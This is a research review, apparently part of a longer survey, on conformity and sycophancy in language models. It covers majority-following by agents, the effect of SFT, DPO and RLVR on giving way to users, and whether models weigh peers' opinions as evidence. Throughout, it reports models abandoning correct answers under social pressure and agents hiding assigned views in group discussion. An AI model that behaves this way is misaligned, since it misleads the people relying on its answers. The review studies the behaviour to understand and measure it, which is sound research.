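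The tasks also have little in common. YS put 20 agents in a discussion of a policy, such as a return to the office, and told 16 of them that they privately opposed it. The main prompt told these agents to fit in. They replied in two or three sentences, and a keyword count classed any reply that didn't lean towards opposition as conforming, even a neutral one. The agents in the consensus experiments had no assigned belief or instruction to fit in, and they answered with a single letter. YS did not vary the size of the majority in a way that would yield a β.

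Assigning agents a belief could hide a link between capability and majority-following. A model that makes better use of its prompt will pay more attention to both the other agents' opinions and its assigned belief, which conflicted in YS's discussions. In the consensus experiment, agents choosing between k and z had no assigned belief, so only the list of other agents' opinions influenced them. If this explains why the results differ, giving each of those agents a private preference for one letter should weaken the link.

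## When in training the tendency appears

Researchers can give the same test to checkpoints from different stages of training to find out whether base models already follow majorities. The results are hard to interpret because most of the tests involve one user instead of a group, and many base models were trained on instructions and answers during mid-training.

### Groups before and after instruction tuning

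In *Conformity in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested conformity to a group directly. They compared the base versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2 7B and Gemma 2 9B with the instruction-tuned assistants that the developers made from them by post-training.

Each model first answered a question alone. If it was right, the researchers put the question into a script in which every earlier participant gave the same wrong answer ("Participant 1: I choose B"), and the model answered next. The script had between two and ten participants, counting the model. The conformity level was the share of these questions on which the model gave the group's wrong answer.

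On questions from MMLU, the instruction-tuned versions conformed less than the base versions in all four families. The drop was large for Llama 3 and Gemma 2 but small for Mistral and Qwen2, whose base versions conformed little. Zhu and colleagues plot these results without exact figures, but they give figures for a test with a single user. In that test, the base version of Llama 3 8B adopted the user's wrong answer on 63.2% of trivia questions, compared with 25.2% for the instruction-tuned version.

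These results are hard to explain if post-training creates conformity, since Llama 3 and Gemma 2 conformed more often before it. But they don't show that the base models were imitating people who conform. A model that merely continues lists would also add another B to a script in which nine lines end in "I choose B". Zhu and colleagues found some support for this explanation in the instruction-tuned Llama model, whose attention on one such question went mostly to the repeated answers. When they replaced those answers with one sentence saying that all the earlier participants had chosen B, conformity fell substantially. The sentence describes the same consensus but gives the model fewer B's to copy.

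The comparison covers only two points in training, so it can't show which part of post-training made the difference. The wrong groups were also always unanimous, so nobody can fit a β to the results.

### Influence and firmness

A model that changes fewer of its answers may be less influenced by the group, or it may already have been more confident in them. Yao and colleagues distinguished these explanations for claims made by one person. They tested 13 checkpoints from five model families on four sets of multiple-choice questions, measuring the probability of each answer letter with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B".

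A model's lead is how far its own answer is ahead of the suggested one, in log-odds, before the suggestion is made. The push is how much the suggestion reduces that lead. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

Post-training multiplied the typical lead by two to twenty, depending on the model family and the questions, while accuracy usually changed by only a few percentage points. A post-trained model can therefore respond more strongly to a claim and still change fewer answers. Suppose a base model has a lead of 1 and a group's wrong answer pushes it by 2, so it switches. If its post-trained version has a lead of 4 and the same group pushes it by 3, it keeps its answer even though the push was larger.

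A model has almost no preference between k and z, so a push of 2 (β = 1 in the formula for P(m)) would make it follow a unanimous list 88% of the time, and a push of 3 (β = 1.5) would make that 95%. Post-training could therefore have raised β even though Zhu and colleagues found a drop in conformity.

Yao and colleagues' measurements of push suggest this is a real possibility. In base models, a claim from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time" had about the same effect as a bare mention of the option. A claim from a professor or the user added only about one unit of log-odds to that effect. In the three families where post-training increased the influence of both the professor and the user, a claim from either then added two to four units, which multiplies the odds by roughly 7 to 55.

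Post-training rarely changed which source or wording had more influence. The researchers picked ten comparisons, such as a professor against an unreliable stranger, and checked them in five pairs of base and released models on four sets of questions. In 196 of the 200 cases, the same source or wording had more influence before and after post-training.

The results were different in conversation, when the user replied to the model's answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three base models that the researchers could measure kept most of their correct answers. They gave up at most 20% at each level of firmness, except that Qwen2.5 gave up more of its less firmly held answers. The released models gave up more than half of their loosely held answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest ones.

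Naming an alternative answer had an even larger effect. Post-trained models followed "I think the answer is B" on 12–52% of the questions they could otherwise answer correctly when it came before the question, and on 61–100% when it came as a reply to their answer. Yao and colleagues conclude that models learn to defer to a claim in the prompt during pretraining and to give way in conversation during post-training.

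### Thirty models through training

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) examines when models start giving way, following 30 open models through 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pretraining. Its tests also involve a single user.

Each test begins with a short first-person account. In one, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The user asks whether the narrator's action was morally wrong or acceptable, and the researchers write the assistant's verdict themselves. They run every account once with each verdict, so that all checkpoints start from the same answers. The user then states the opposite opinion, challenges the verdict without offering another, or makes a neutral remark about having looked at the question again that evening. The researchers compare the probabilities the model gives to "wrong" and "acceptable" as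 its second verdict.

The neutral remark is needed because early checkpoints change their verdicts for no apparent reason. At the end of its first pretraining stage, OLMo 3 7B switched 46% of the time after the neutral remark, which is close to guessing. It switched 70% of the time after an opposing opinion, so Huang and Cai gave the checkpoint a score of 0.24, the difference between the two rates.

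The score had reached 0.59 by step 2,000 of mid-training, the stage at which OLMo 3's developers introduced instruction data. Part of the rise must reflect the model learning to stand by a verdict even without pressure. A model that switches 46% of the time without pressure can't score above 0.54, so that rate must have fallen to 41% or less. But the user's opinion also gained influence. Huang and Cai held the assistant's verdict fixed and compared what happened when the user said "wrong" and when the user said "acceptable". The difference grew over the same period.

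When the assistant had not yet given a verdict, the user's opinion had about the same influence after mid-training as before. The jump was therefore specific to conversations in which the assistant had already answered.

The tendency developed differently in other models. K2-Horizon 3.7B followed the majority from its first published checkpoint and showed no lasting trend over the 53 checkpoints before post-training. Apertus 8B scored between 0.08 and 0.26 throughout pretraining, although its pretraining text included some instruction-style material. Its score then rose from 0.10 to 0.27 during supervised fine-tuning and ended at 0.30. Across 29 models, the score typically changed by 0.11 between the base model and the final one, rising in some and falling in others. The Instruct version of OLMo 3 7B followed the majority less than its base model did, while the Think version, trained to reason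 at length, followed it more.

Because of these differences, a tendency that appears before post-training didn't necessarily come from human writing. OLMo 3's rise came before post-training, but it coincided with text that looks much like SFT data. The rise doesn't fit the rating explanation well either, because mid-training doesn't reward responses for pleasing a rater. It probably best fits the idea that example answers teach a model to use whatever is in its prompt, which would also fit Apertus. However, Huang and Cai warn that the data, the training objective and the length of training often change together, so they can locate a change without isolating its cause.

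### Which questions a model gives way on

Two models can yield to an opposing opinion equally often but on different questions. Huang and Cai recorded how strongly the opposing opinion affected each checkpoint on each of 240 accounts. They removed whatever they could predict from the model's answers without pressure, then tested how well each checkpoint's pattern predicted the released model's pattern. On their scale, 0 means the checkpoint's pattern adds nothing to the prediction and 1 means a perfect match.

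The typical base model scored 0.03. In a closer comparison of six released models, each model's own DPO checkpoint scored between 0.85 and 0.98, while other models trained from the same base scored at most 0.44. For example, Hermes 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct share a base model, but the opposing opinion affected them differently on the peanut account. Hermes 3's chance of dropping its verdict rose from 12% to 94%, while Llama's rose only from 49% to 60%.

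So post-training largely determines which questions a model gives way on, even when it hardly changes how often the model does so. The exceptions are five versions of OLMo 3 7B trained with reinforcement learning on the base model without SFT. For those, the base model scored between 0.33 and 0.94 in a similar comparison that pooled several kinds of pressure. If group pressure works the same way, two assistants built on one base model could have a similar average β and still follow the majority on different political topics.

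### Three families and three tests

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, asked whether preference optimisation is the source of sycophancy, as is often assumed. They ran three tests on SmolLM3 3B, a small model from Hugging Face, and on OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B.

In the factual test, a user disputes the model's correct answer to a maths or medical question and suggests a wrong one. The score is the share of disputes that lead the model to change to a wrong answer. In the opinion test, users describe themselves and their views before asking a question. The score is how often the model takes their side, so 50% is neutral. The social test measures how often the model's advice comforts the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing.

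| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference optimisation | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Factual | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Factual | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
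| Social | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Social | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Social | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference optimisation raised the score in only four of the nine rows, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Yang and colleagues also note that the SFT checkpoints had reached at least 85% of the final score in every row. This figure understates the later stages' effect in the opinion test, because a neutral model scores 50% there. OLMo 3 was 29.6 points above neutral after SFT and 43.5 points above it at the end, so the later stages accounted for about a third of its lean towards the user.

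SFT didn't have a consistent effect either. Scores were higher after SFT for opinions and advice, but lower on the factual test. For SmolLM3, the drop on the factual test came before SFT. Its score fell from 65.9% to 24.5% at an intermediate mid-training checkpoint, and SFT then raised it to 53.4%.

Yang and colleagues also measured how strongly the training data activated each model's internal direction for sycophancy. The average SFT example was about as sycophantic as the average preference example, and the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. The number of examples may not be the right comparison for DPO, though, because the chosen responses activated the direction more than the rejected ones in all three families. Frontier models trained with preference optimisation wrote a sizeable part of the SFT data, so raters' tastes may have reached the student models through SFT.

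### The conflict over OLMo 3

Blank and colleagues found that DPO more than doubled how often OLMo 3 7B gave way, from 12.5% to 31.6%, and that RLVR then changed the rate little. Yang and colleagues found that RLVR added more than DPO did, 4.1 points compared with 3.3 in their factual test and 11.7 compared with 2.2 in their opinion test. Both teams tested the same three published checkpoints, so the difference must come from how they tested them.

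The two tests differed most in their objections. Blank and colleagues' figures come from objections that name no alternative answer, while every objection in the factual test names a wrong one, sometimes with invented reasoning or a fake citation. When Blank and colleagues also named a wrong answer, OLMo 3 gave way almost every time even before DPO, which left no room for an increase. But a ceiling can't be the whole explanation, because OLMo 3 started at 60.5% in the factual test.

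In the factual test, half of the objections come after the model has answered, and the other half come as a note before the question in a new conversation. Yao and colleagues found that training affects these two kinds of pressure differently, so an average over both could hide a change in one. The factual test also let the model write several hundred words and redo a calculation, whereas Blank and colleagues asked for a single letter.

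The measured effect of training also depends on the starting point. Blank and colleagues used only questions that all 49 of their models answered correctly, which was 7% of the original set. The SFT checkpoint gave way 12.5% of the time on these questions, but 22.6% of the time in a side test on questions that it had itself answered correctly. The easy questions thus lowered the rate that DPO then doubled. The choice of first checkpoint can also reverse the direction of the change. OLMo 3's factual score rose from 60.5% after SFT to 67.9% at the end of training, but its base model had scored 78.4%. Huang and Cai likewise found that the Instruct version gave way less than the base model.

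Percentage points also make the RLVR effect look too small. The rise from 81.8% to 93.5% in the opinion test adds about 1.2 to the log-odds, the same as the rise from 12.5% to 31.6% that Blank and colleagues found. The two results are compatible because Blank and colleagues didn't test opinions. DPO made OLMo 3 more likely to drop an answer when a user merely objected, and RLVR made it more likely to side with a user's views.

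All three teams that compared Tülu 3's training stages found that DPO made the model give way less often on factual questions. Their agreement makes it more likely that the differences between OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 come from the training recipes and not from the tests.

### Why base models are hard to score

A base model may respond to a question by writing another question or repeating itself. Yang and colleagues found an extreme case when they showed models forum posts by people whom other readers had judged to be at fault, and asked for one of two verdicts. SmolLM3's base model sided with the poster 0.2% of the time, and OLMo 3's did so 99.7% of the time. Each model gave nearly the same verdict regardless of what the post said.

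Removing incoherent or irrelevant responses helps, but it also changes the result. In the social test, only 15–48% of the base models' responses were coherent and relevant. OLMo 3's base model comforted the user in 26% of all its responses to open-ended questions, but in 47% of the coherent and relevant ones. Filtering reduces the apparent effect of SFT on comforting from 57 percentage points to 37.

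Token probabilities avoid much of this trouble. Researchers can compare the probabilities of "A" and "B", or "wrong" and "acceptable", without waiting for the model to write either. But the comparison gives a result even when the model was unlikely to write any of the allowed answers. To check for this, Yao and colleagues let each model continue writing and compared the letter it wrote with the most probable one. The two matched at least 98.5% of the time in nearly every condition, but the Mistral base model sometimes wrote no letter. They left OLMo 2's base model out of the conversation test because it stopped answering with letters.

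Huang and Cai added a comprehension check, in which they asked each checkpoint questions with known answers and flagged the checkpoints that failed. Early OLMo 3 checkpoints failed when the conversation used the special formatting of the finished assistant, so the evidence for the rise from 0.24 to 0.59 is limited to prompts with plain "User" and "Assistant" labels.

Yang and colleagues' factual test lacks a control like Huang and Cai's neutral remark, so some of the 59–78% that base models scored on it may reflect instability rather than deference.

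Yao and colleagues found that base models mostly withstand a bare objection, while Huang and Cai found that most models already gave way before post-training. The number of options may explain the difference. "I don't think that's right" leaves three other answers to choose from when a question has four options, but points to the only alternative when it has two. Huang and Cai's accounts always had two possible verdicts, and the exception to Yao and colleagues' finding was a set of two-option questions.

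### Having a preference and expressing it

A base model can favour an answer without often giving it. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) shows this with questions that have many valid answers. Parikh asked 105 models to name an example from each of 96 categories, such as trees, tools and flowers, up to eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the models' answers for trees, compared with 31% of people's first answers in an earlier survey. When asked simply to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

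No model saw another's answers, so the census measures agreement between models (the bias h) and reveals nothing about majority-following (β).

Parikh then asked checkpoints of open models the same questions. OLMo 3.1 32B gave the most common answer in a category 23% of the time as a base model, 54% after SFT, 58% after DPO and 57% after reinforcement learning. The largest increase also came with SFT for OLMo 3 7B (from 25% to 37%) and Tülu 3 8B (from 5% to 22%). From these figures alone, SFT would seem to have created the preference.

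Parikh also looked at the probabilities, however, taking about six popular answers in each category and checking which one each base model rated most likely. That answer was the panel's favourite in 56–68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. For OLMo 3.1 32B, the figure was 68% both before and after SFT. SFT mostly taught the model to give an answer it already favoured, and to give it more consistently.

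"Serendipity" may be an exception. The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B never picked it in 199 attempts, and the SFT version picked it 27 times in 198. Parikh doesn't report the base model's probability for the word, so SFT could have introduced this preference or revealed one that was already in the base model.

The same distinction applies to conformity. If a base model answers a list of friends' opinions with a rambling story, the β estimated from its written replies will be near zero even if its probabilities shift steadily towards the popular letter. A steep curve that first appears in written answers after SFT would therefore be weak evidence that SFT created the tendency to conform.

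### From one user to a list of peers

Some of the evidence about users is more relevant to groups than the rest. An agent choosing between k and z hasn't answered yet, so nobody is challenging its answer. Its situation is much closer to reading a claim in a prompt than to defending an answer in conversation. The findings that point most clearly to post-training, such as the effect of DPO on responses to "Are you sure?", are therefore the least relevant to majority-following. OLMo 3's jump at mid-training is similarly uninformative, since it appeared only when there was an earlier verdict to defend.

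Deference to a claim in the prompt is more relevant, and Yao and colleagues found it in every base model they tested. In the one direct comparison of deference to users and deference to groups, Zhu and colleagues also found both in the base version of Llama 3 8B. Both fell after instruction tuning, but this is a single pair of models, and greater firmness could have lowered both.

Knowing exactly how a model treats one claim wouldn't be enough to work out its β. Suppose each mention of a letter added a fixed amount c to that letter's log-odds. A list with 30 A's and 20 B's would then favour A by 10c, and a list with 300 A's and 200 B's would favour it by 100c. In the formula, β would equal cN/2, so it would grow in proportion to the group's size, N. De Marzo and colleagues found no growth on that scale in either of their studies. A model must be doing something closer to comparing shares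 than to adding up individual claims, and tests with one user can't show when it learned to do so.

The evidence therefore counts strongly against the claim that a model needs post-training to move towards what others in its prompt have chosen. We can infer much less from it about how steep the curve was before post-training. A base model with a β of 0.5 and a released version with a β of 3 would fit everything these studies found, and in that case post-training would account for most of the consensus that De Marzo and colleagues observed.

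## Whether models treat the majority as evidence

When a model sides with the majority, it may be making a sensible inference, because an answer that many people reach independently is more likely to be right. It may also tend to agree regardless of what the others know. Psychologists make a similar distinction in people between informational and normative influence. To tell the two apart in a model, researchers have to check whether its answers shift more when the other opinions carry more information.

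The four explanations make only loose predictions about whether models treat the majority as evidence. If ratings taught models to agree, a group should sway them even when its members have no information about the answer. If models have a general ability to use whatever is in the prompt, informed opinions should sway them more than uninformed ones. If models imitate human writing, they should show some of both patterns, because people do. The prompt explanation predicts that the effect depends on the wording.

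### Five peers who agree

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and a model has no idea which is right. Five peers, each right 60% of the time, answer independently and all choose B. If B is right, the chance that all five choose it is 0.6⁵, or 7.8%. If A is right, all five must be wrong, and the chance is 0.4⁵, or 1.0%. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds, here 1 to 1, by the ratio of these two chances. The odds on B become (0.6/0.4)⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, a probability of 88%.

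Whether a model should follow the majority also depends on its starting odds. A model that was 95% sure of A (19 to 1) should still prefer A after hearing from the five peers, at odds of 2.5 to 1. Switching to the majority's answer would be a mistake here, although it was reasonable in the first case, so a conformity rate that mixes such cases is a poor measure of how well a model reasons.

If four of the peers copied the first, their agreement adds nothing, and the odds on B are 1.5 to 1, or 60%. Most real groups fall between copying and full independence, because their members share sources or habits of thought. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated exact values for three agreeing reports that come from one source and are each right 65% of the time. The three are worth 1.7 independent reports if the correlation between their errors is 0.3,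 and only 1.3 if it is 0.6.

If a model treated votes like these as independent and added them up, the majority force β would be about 10 for a list of 50 and 200 for a list of 1,000. De Marzo and colleagues found no such growth. But all their agents were copies of one model, and a careful reasoner who knew that would expect the copies to share mistakes and would give little weight to the extra votes.

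### When neither option is right

This reasoning does not apply to k and z, because a peer cannot be right 60% of the time about a question with no right answer. The two probabilities in the calculation are equal, so their ratio is 1 and the odds do not change, however long the list is.

The list may still be evidence about something else. A model could interpret the question as being about what a person with these friends would say, since friends tend to resemble one another. It could guess that the person who wrote the prompt included the list because the answer should reflect it. It might also guess that the friends know of some difference between k and z, or that a shared label will be useful later. These guesses are all reasonable, and any of them would be a reason to follow the majority. The consensus experiments show that models follow a majority that provides no evidence about the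 truth, but they do not rule out any of these guesses.

Popularity is some guide to quality, so matters of taste fall between the choice of k or z and a factual question. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) compared models with the people in Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which visitors to a website could see how often others had downloaded each song. Seeing other agents' recommendations moved the models away from their independent judgement about nine times as far as download counts had moved people, or four times as far when items were ranked by popularity. Models that reason before answering moved much less than the others, and GPT-5 came close to the human figure in the ranked version. The tasks differed too much for an exact comparison, but gaps this large are evidence against the idea that models simply reproduce the human degree of conformity.

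### Ten sentences and six frontier models

In the most recent test of frontier models, *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (October 2026), Rajasekaran and Vasileiou varied how plausible the group's answer was. They tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon.

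Each model filled the blank in each of ten sentences 100 times. Words it wrote at least five times counted as preferred. Another model then supplied words that the tested model had never written, at three distances in meaning from its favourite. The tested model then answered multiple-choice questions, each offering a pair of these words and two fillers. It answered each question 100 times alone and 100 times after seeing the answers of 1, 2, 5 or 10 invented participants, who all gave whichever word of the pair it had chosen less often alone. The shift is how much more often it chose that word after seeing their answers.

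| The model's favourite word paired with | Average shift with ten participants | Questions with a significant rise |
|---|---|---|
| Another preferred word | 49 points | 31 of 36 |
| An unused word, close in meaning | 30 points | 38 of 60 |
| An unused word, somewhat similar | 24 points | 28 of 60 |
| An unused word, far in meaning | 0 points | 0 of 60 |

For a sentence about a student facing trigonometry problems in an exam, GPT-6 Sol always chose "dread" over "anxiety" when alone. When five participants said "anxiety", it chose "anxiety" 96% of the time. It switched to "unease" 36% of the time when five participants said "unease", but never to "excitement", however many said it. All six models showed the same general pattern, though the shift towards another preferred word ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In two questions the group had the opposite effect.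 One model described an empty gallery as "deserted" 43% of the time when alone, but 2% of the time after five participants said "deserted".

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou label the shift towards preferred words informational, because the group may settle a choice the model was unsure about. They call the shift towards unused words closer to normative, but add that they don't mean the model feels social pressure. The second label is hard to defend, because a model may still prefer a word it never wrote once someone offers it. GPT-6 Luna never wrote "alienation" in a sentence about a boy at a new school, yet it picked "alienation" over its own favourite, "loneliness", 74% of the time when it saw both. The invented group then argued for "loneliness", so this question counts as normative although the group was backing the model's favourite word. The words far in meaning are the closest match to Asch's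 experiment, in which the group's answer was plainly wrong, and the models didn't shift towards those words.

Even that zero may not mean the group had no effect. Suppose a group multiplies the odds of its word by 50. A word that the model would choose 10% of the time rises to 85%, but one that it would choose once in 100,000 times rises only to about once in 2,000, and 100 samples would probably miss it. Bayes' rule multiplies odds in this way, but so does any process that adds a fixed amount to a word's score, including copying and a trained habit of agreeing. The results rule out a pull strong enough to overcome a model's clear judgement, but they don't otherwise favour any of the four explanations. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with models adopting a source's errors more often when they already found those errors plausible.

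The effect of group size is more informative. With one participant, the average shift towards another preferred word was 22 points. For every type of question that showed a shift, the shift grew as the group increased to five participants, then changed by less than 3 points. All these groups were unanimous, so a model that used only the share of participants giving each answer would have shifted as much with one participant as with ten, while a model that added up independent votes would have kept shifting as the group grew. A reasoner who expects peers to make the same errors would level off, as people do in Asch's task.

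### Giving way when certain

In *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (May 2026), Guo, Yan and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds of influence by measuring how sure a model was beforehand. Their test, MUSE, involves a single user, not a group. They gave seven post-trained models, including Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4, multiple-choice questions on medicine, economics and business. They asked most models each question 100 times (GPT-5.4 50 times) and counted a model as certain if it gave the same answer every time. In a new conversation, the model answered a version with four options. The user then brought up a fifth option, which was always wrong, and asked the model to choose between it and its first answer.

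Models switched more often when they were uncertain. Averaged over the seven models, the switching rate was 40% when uncertain and 29% when certain on medical diagnosis, 35% and 25% on treatment, 38% and 10% on economics, and 30% and 16% on business. On economics, Llama 3.3 70B switched 77% of the time when uncertain and 7% when certain, while Olmo 3.1 32B's rate hardly differed between the two conditions on business or treatment. Guo and colleagues call switching under certainty pure sycophancy and attribute it to alignment training. They call the rest uncertainty-driven conformity.

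Uncertainty clearly matters, but the split between "certain" and "uncertain" answers is less clean than those labels suggest. A model that gives an answer 99% of the time will still give it 100 times in a row in 37% of such tests, so some of the answers labeled "certain" were not certain. In the main test, the user said only "Consider this alternative option", which doesn't claim that the option is right, so a model that switched had no stated opinion to agree with. The study included no base models, so it can't show that alignment training caused any of the switching. The effect of uncertainty also doesn't require a separate mechanism, because Yao and colleagues' measurements of lead and push imply that the same push overturns a weakly held answer but not a firm one.

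A better dividing line would be whether the model's belief changes more than Bayes' rule justifies. *BASIL* (2025) uses this comparison for single users and counts as sycophancy only the part of the change that the new information doesn't justify. For groups, the role of certainty is less clear, because Bellina and colleagues found that a model's confidence made no significant difference once they controlled for question difficulty.

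### One clue and three advisers

Economists study rational imitation with information cascades, in which each person has a private clue and sees what others decided. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (August 2025) gave this task to nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Each model played a doctor, a lawyer or an investment analyst, and received one clue and the decisions of one to three advisers. The prompt stated the accuracy of each, and the model reasoned in writing before answering.

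The models clearly used the evidence, choosing the option it favoured 85–94% of the time when it was weak and nearly always when it was stronger. The researchers estimated how much weight the models gave each source, where 1 is the weight that Bayes' rule prescribes. The last two columns convert each weight into the source accuracy that would justify it.

| Task | Stated accuracy | Weight of own clue | Weight of an adviser | Assumed accuracy of clue | Assumed accuracy of adviser |
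|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 54% | 58% |
| Medical | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 60% | 61% |
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 67% | 65% |

In the legal task, the models gave advisers too much weight, and when one adviser contradicted the clue they kept to the clue only 40% of the time. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* interprets this as a shift towards normative-like conformity under high uncertainty. The conversion suggests that the models may instead have responded too little to the stated accuracies, since they treated advisers as 58–65% accurate when the stated range was 55–70%. They would then overrate weak advisers and underrate good ones without any pull towards agreement. This doesn't explain why they didn't also overrate the legal clue, although the gap between 54% and 58% is small. Each accuracy level was also paired with a different profession,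 so the subject could have made the difference.

The models gave human and AI advisers nearly the same weight. This counts slightly against the idea that models follow peers because training taught them to please people. The study tested only finished models, so it can't show whether the behaviour comes from human text or from RLHF.

Evidence can also change a reasoner's beliefs in ways that look odd. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight small models revised a stated probability after hearing one peer's. Some ended up outside the range of the two opinions, and some moved away from the peer. Neither can happen in the classical theory of consensus, where agents average their views, but either can be rational. If two people with independent evidence are each 70% sure, their combined evidence justifies 84%. Someone who is 90% sure and hears from an independent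 peer who is 60% sure should rise to 93%, which is further from the peer. Dhayalkar proposes a better test of blind assent: whether the peers' influence raises belief in true and false claims equally. In simulations based on these measurements, groups running on four of the eight models became confident of false claims.

### Noticing copies

A model that treats opinions as evidence should account for whether they are independent. Some of the newest models can do this exactly, at least when the prompt spells out the problem. Shao and colleagues told models how accurate each report was, which reports shared a source and how strongly their errors were related. When three agreeing reports were worth 1.70 independent ones, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both gave them a weight of 1.70. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them 2.6, and it gave 2.9 to three exact copies, which should count as one report. GPT-6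 Luna stayed too close to the starting odds. Of these four models, only the two accurate ones had been set to reason before answering.

A model that can discount copied reports may not do so unprompted. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models conflicting reports and varied whether the reports had independent origins. Varying this changed GPT-5.4's choices by 70 points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 55, but changed those of GPT-6 Sol and Qwen3.8 27B by less than one point. GPT-6 Sol may have had little room to respond, because it always sided with the source that had the better record. Qwen3.8 27B didn't use the sources' reliability either, although it could name the more reliable source 99.5% of the time.

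Older and smaller models seem to reason less carefully. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) tested six open models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on questions the models had just answered correctly. The models abandoned 10.3% of these answers when asked to double-check, and 66.5% when shown six lines asserting a wrong answer with no speaker named. The rate was 57.4% when each line came from a numbered person and 79.4% when the lines came from a panel of experts. Most of the apparent conformity in these models therefore doesn't require a group.

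Hu and Qu also compared repeating a line with adding speakers in two of the models. One bare line changed 91.6% of the answers and six identical lines changed 74.7%, while one named speaker changed 51.3% and six changed 62.7%. Answers changed more often with more speakers but not with more copies, which is reasonable. But a sensible reader would not trust one anonymous line more than six people. When the prompt described the text as an unrelated random string, the rate fell from 97% to 52%, so the models took some account of whether the text was evidence but still followed it about half the time when it was not. This fits a general habit of using whatever is in the prompt better than imitation of human conformity. Simple copying of letters doesn't explain why describing the text as random lowered the rate.

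### Votes that others can see

Comparing public and secret votes is a more direct test of normative influence. Whether a ballot is secret has no bearing on which option is better, so the peers' knowledge can't explain a difference between the two kinds of vote. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito and colleagues made this comparison with their vote between an apple and a banana. They gave each of six models a private preference, had a few peers state the opposite one, and changed one sentence at a time.

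With four peers, four of the six models switched more often when the ballot was named than when it was secret. Five switched more often when told that the vote would count in a performance review. GPT-5.1 barely reacted to a named ballot but reacted strongly to the review. Telling the models that they would keep working with these peers raised conformity in four of them. Llama 3.1 70B couldn't conform more because it already switched every time with a named ballot. Five models also conformed more when the peers had seen the room and noted its colours and lighting, which is informational influence. Llama 3.1 8B responded to none of these changes.

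This is good evidence that something besides the peers' knowledge affects the vote. The 120 runs per condition are weaker evidence than they appear, because the researchers set five of the six models to a temperature of 0 or 0.1, where repeats of a prompt give nearly the same answer. A sentence about performance reviews may also work as a hint about what the prompt's writer expects. The results favour the prompt explanation, since one sentence changed the outcome. They also fit the explanation that models imitate people, who conform more in public too. A procedure that only copies or counts fruit can't explain them. Preference optimisation could explain them if it taught models to avoid conflict.

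Bito and colleagues also compared activations in Llama 3.1 70B. They subtracted those for a secret ballot from those for a named one, and those for uninformed peers from those for informed peers. The two differences pointed in dissimilar directions up to about layer 25, and they suggest that the two kinds of conformity have separate mechanisms. But a sentence about ballots and a sentence about wall colours would produce different activations even in a model that never conformed.

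*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that this kind of conformity isn't yet a social norm, because a norm depends on other members of the community to maintain it. The paper suggests that models inherited a stake in being accepted from pretraining, since base models conform and instruction tuning reduced their conformity. But the base models that Zhu and colleagues tested would also have conformed if they were only continuing a list, so their conformity isn't enough to show that they have such a stake.

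Another way to look for a pull towards agreement is to compare what agents say in private and in public. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS first asked each agent what it thought of a policy and promised that nobody else would see the reply. The agents then discussed the policy in a group. Across 100 scenarios, those assigned a private objection failed to voice it 64–94% of the time, depending on the model. Silence was most common on social and family matters (96%) and least common on politics (78%). When one participant openly objected and asked whether anyone else felt the same, opposition spread in 48% of the scenarios with GPT-4o, at most 26% with the other models and none with Kimi K2.7.

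The instruction to fit in may explain much of this, but not all of it, because the rate was still 52–92% when YS removed both that instruction and the claim that most people supported the policy. The private answers are weaker evidence than they seem, because they repeat a belief the prompt had just supplied and YS collected them before the discussion. An agent that stopped objecting may have been hiding its assigned view or may have been persuaded, and only a second private question after the discussion could show which. The study therefore doesn't favour any of the four explanations, though it shows again that the prompt matters.

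### The price of resistance

If models often follow groups for good reason, then training or instructing them to resist should also make them reject some correct answers. Hussain and Nielbo measured this effect in 23 open-weight models in August 2026, in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*. Each model answered alone and then again after reading that several peers agreed on a different answer. Resistance is how often a model kept a right answer when the peers were wrong, and receptivity is how often it gave up a wrong answer when they were right.

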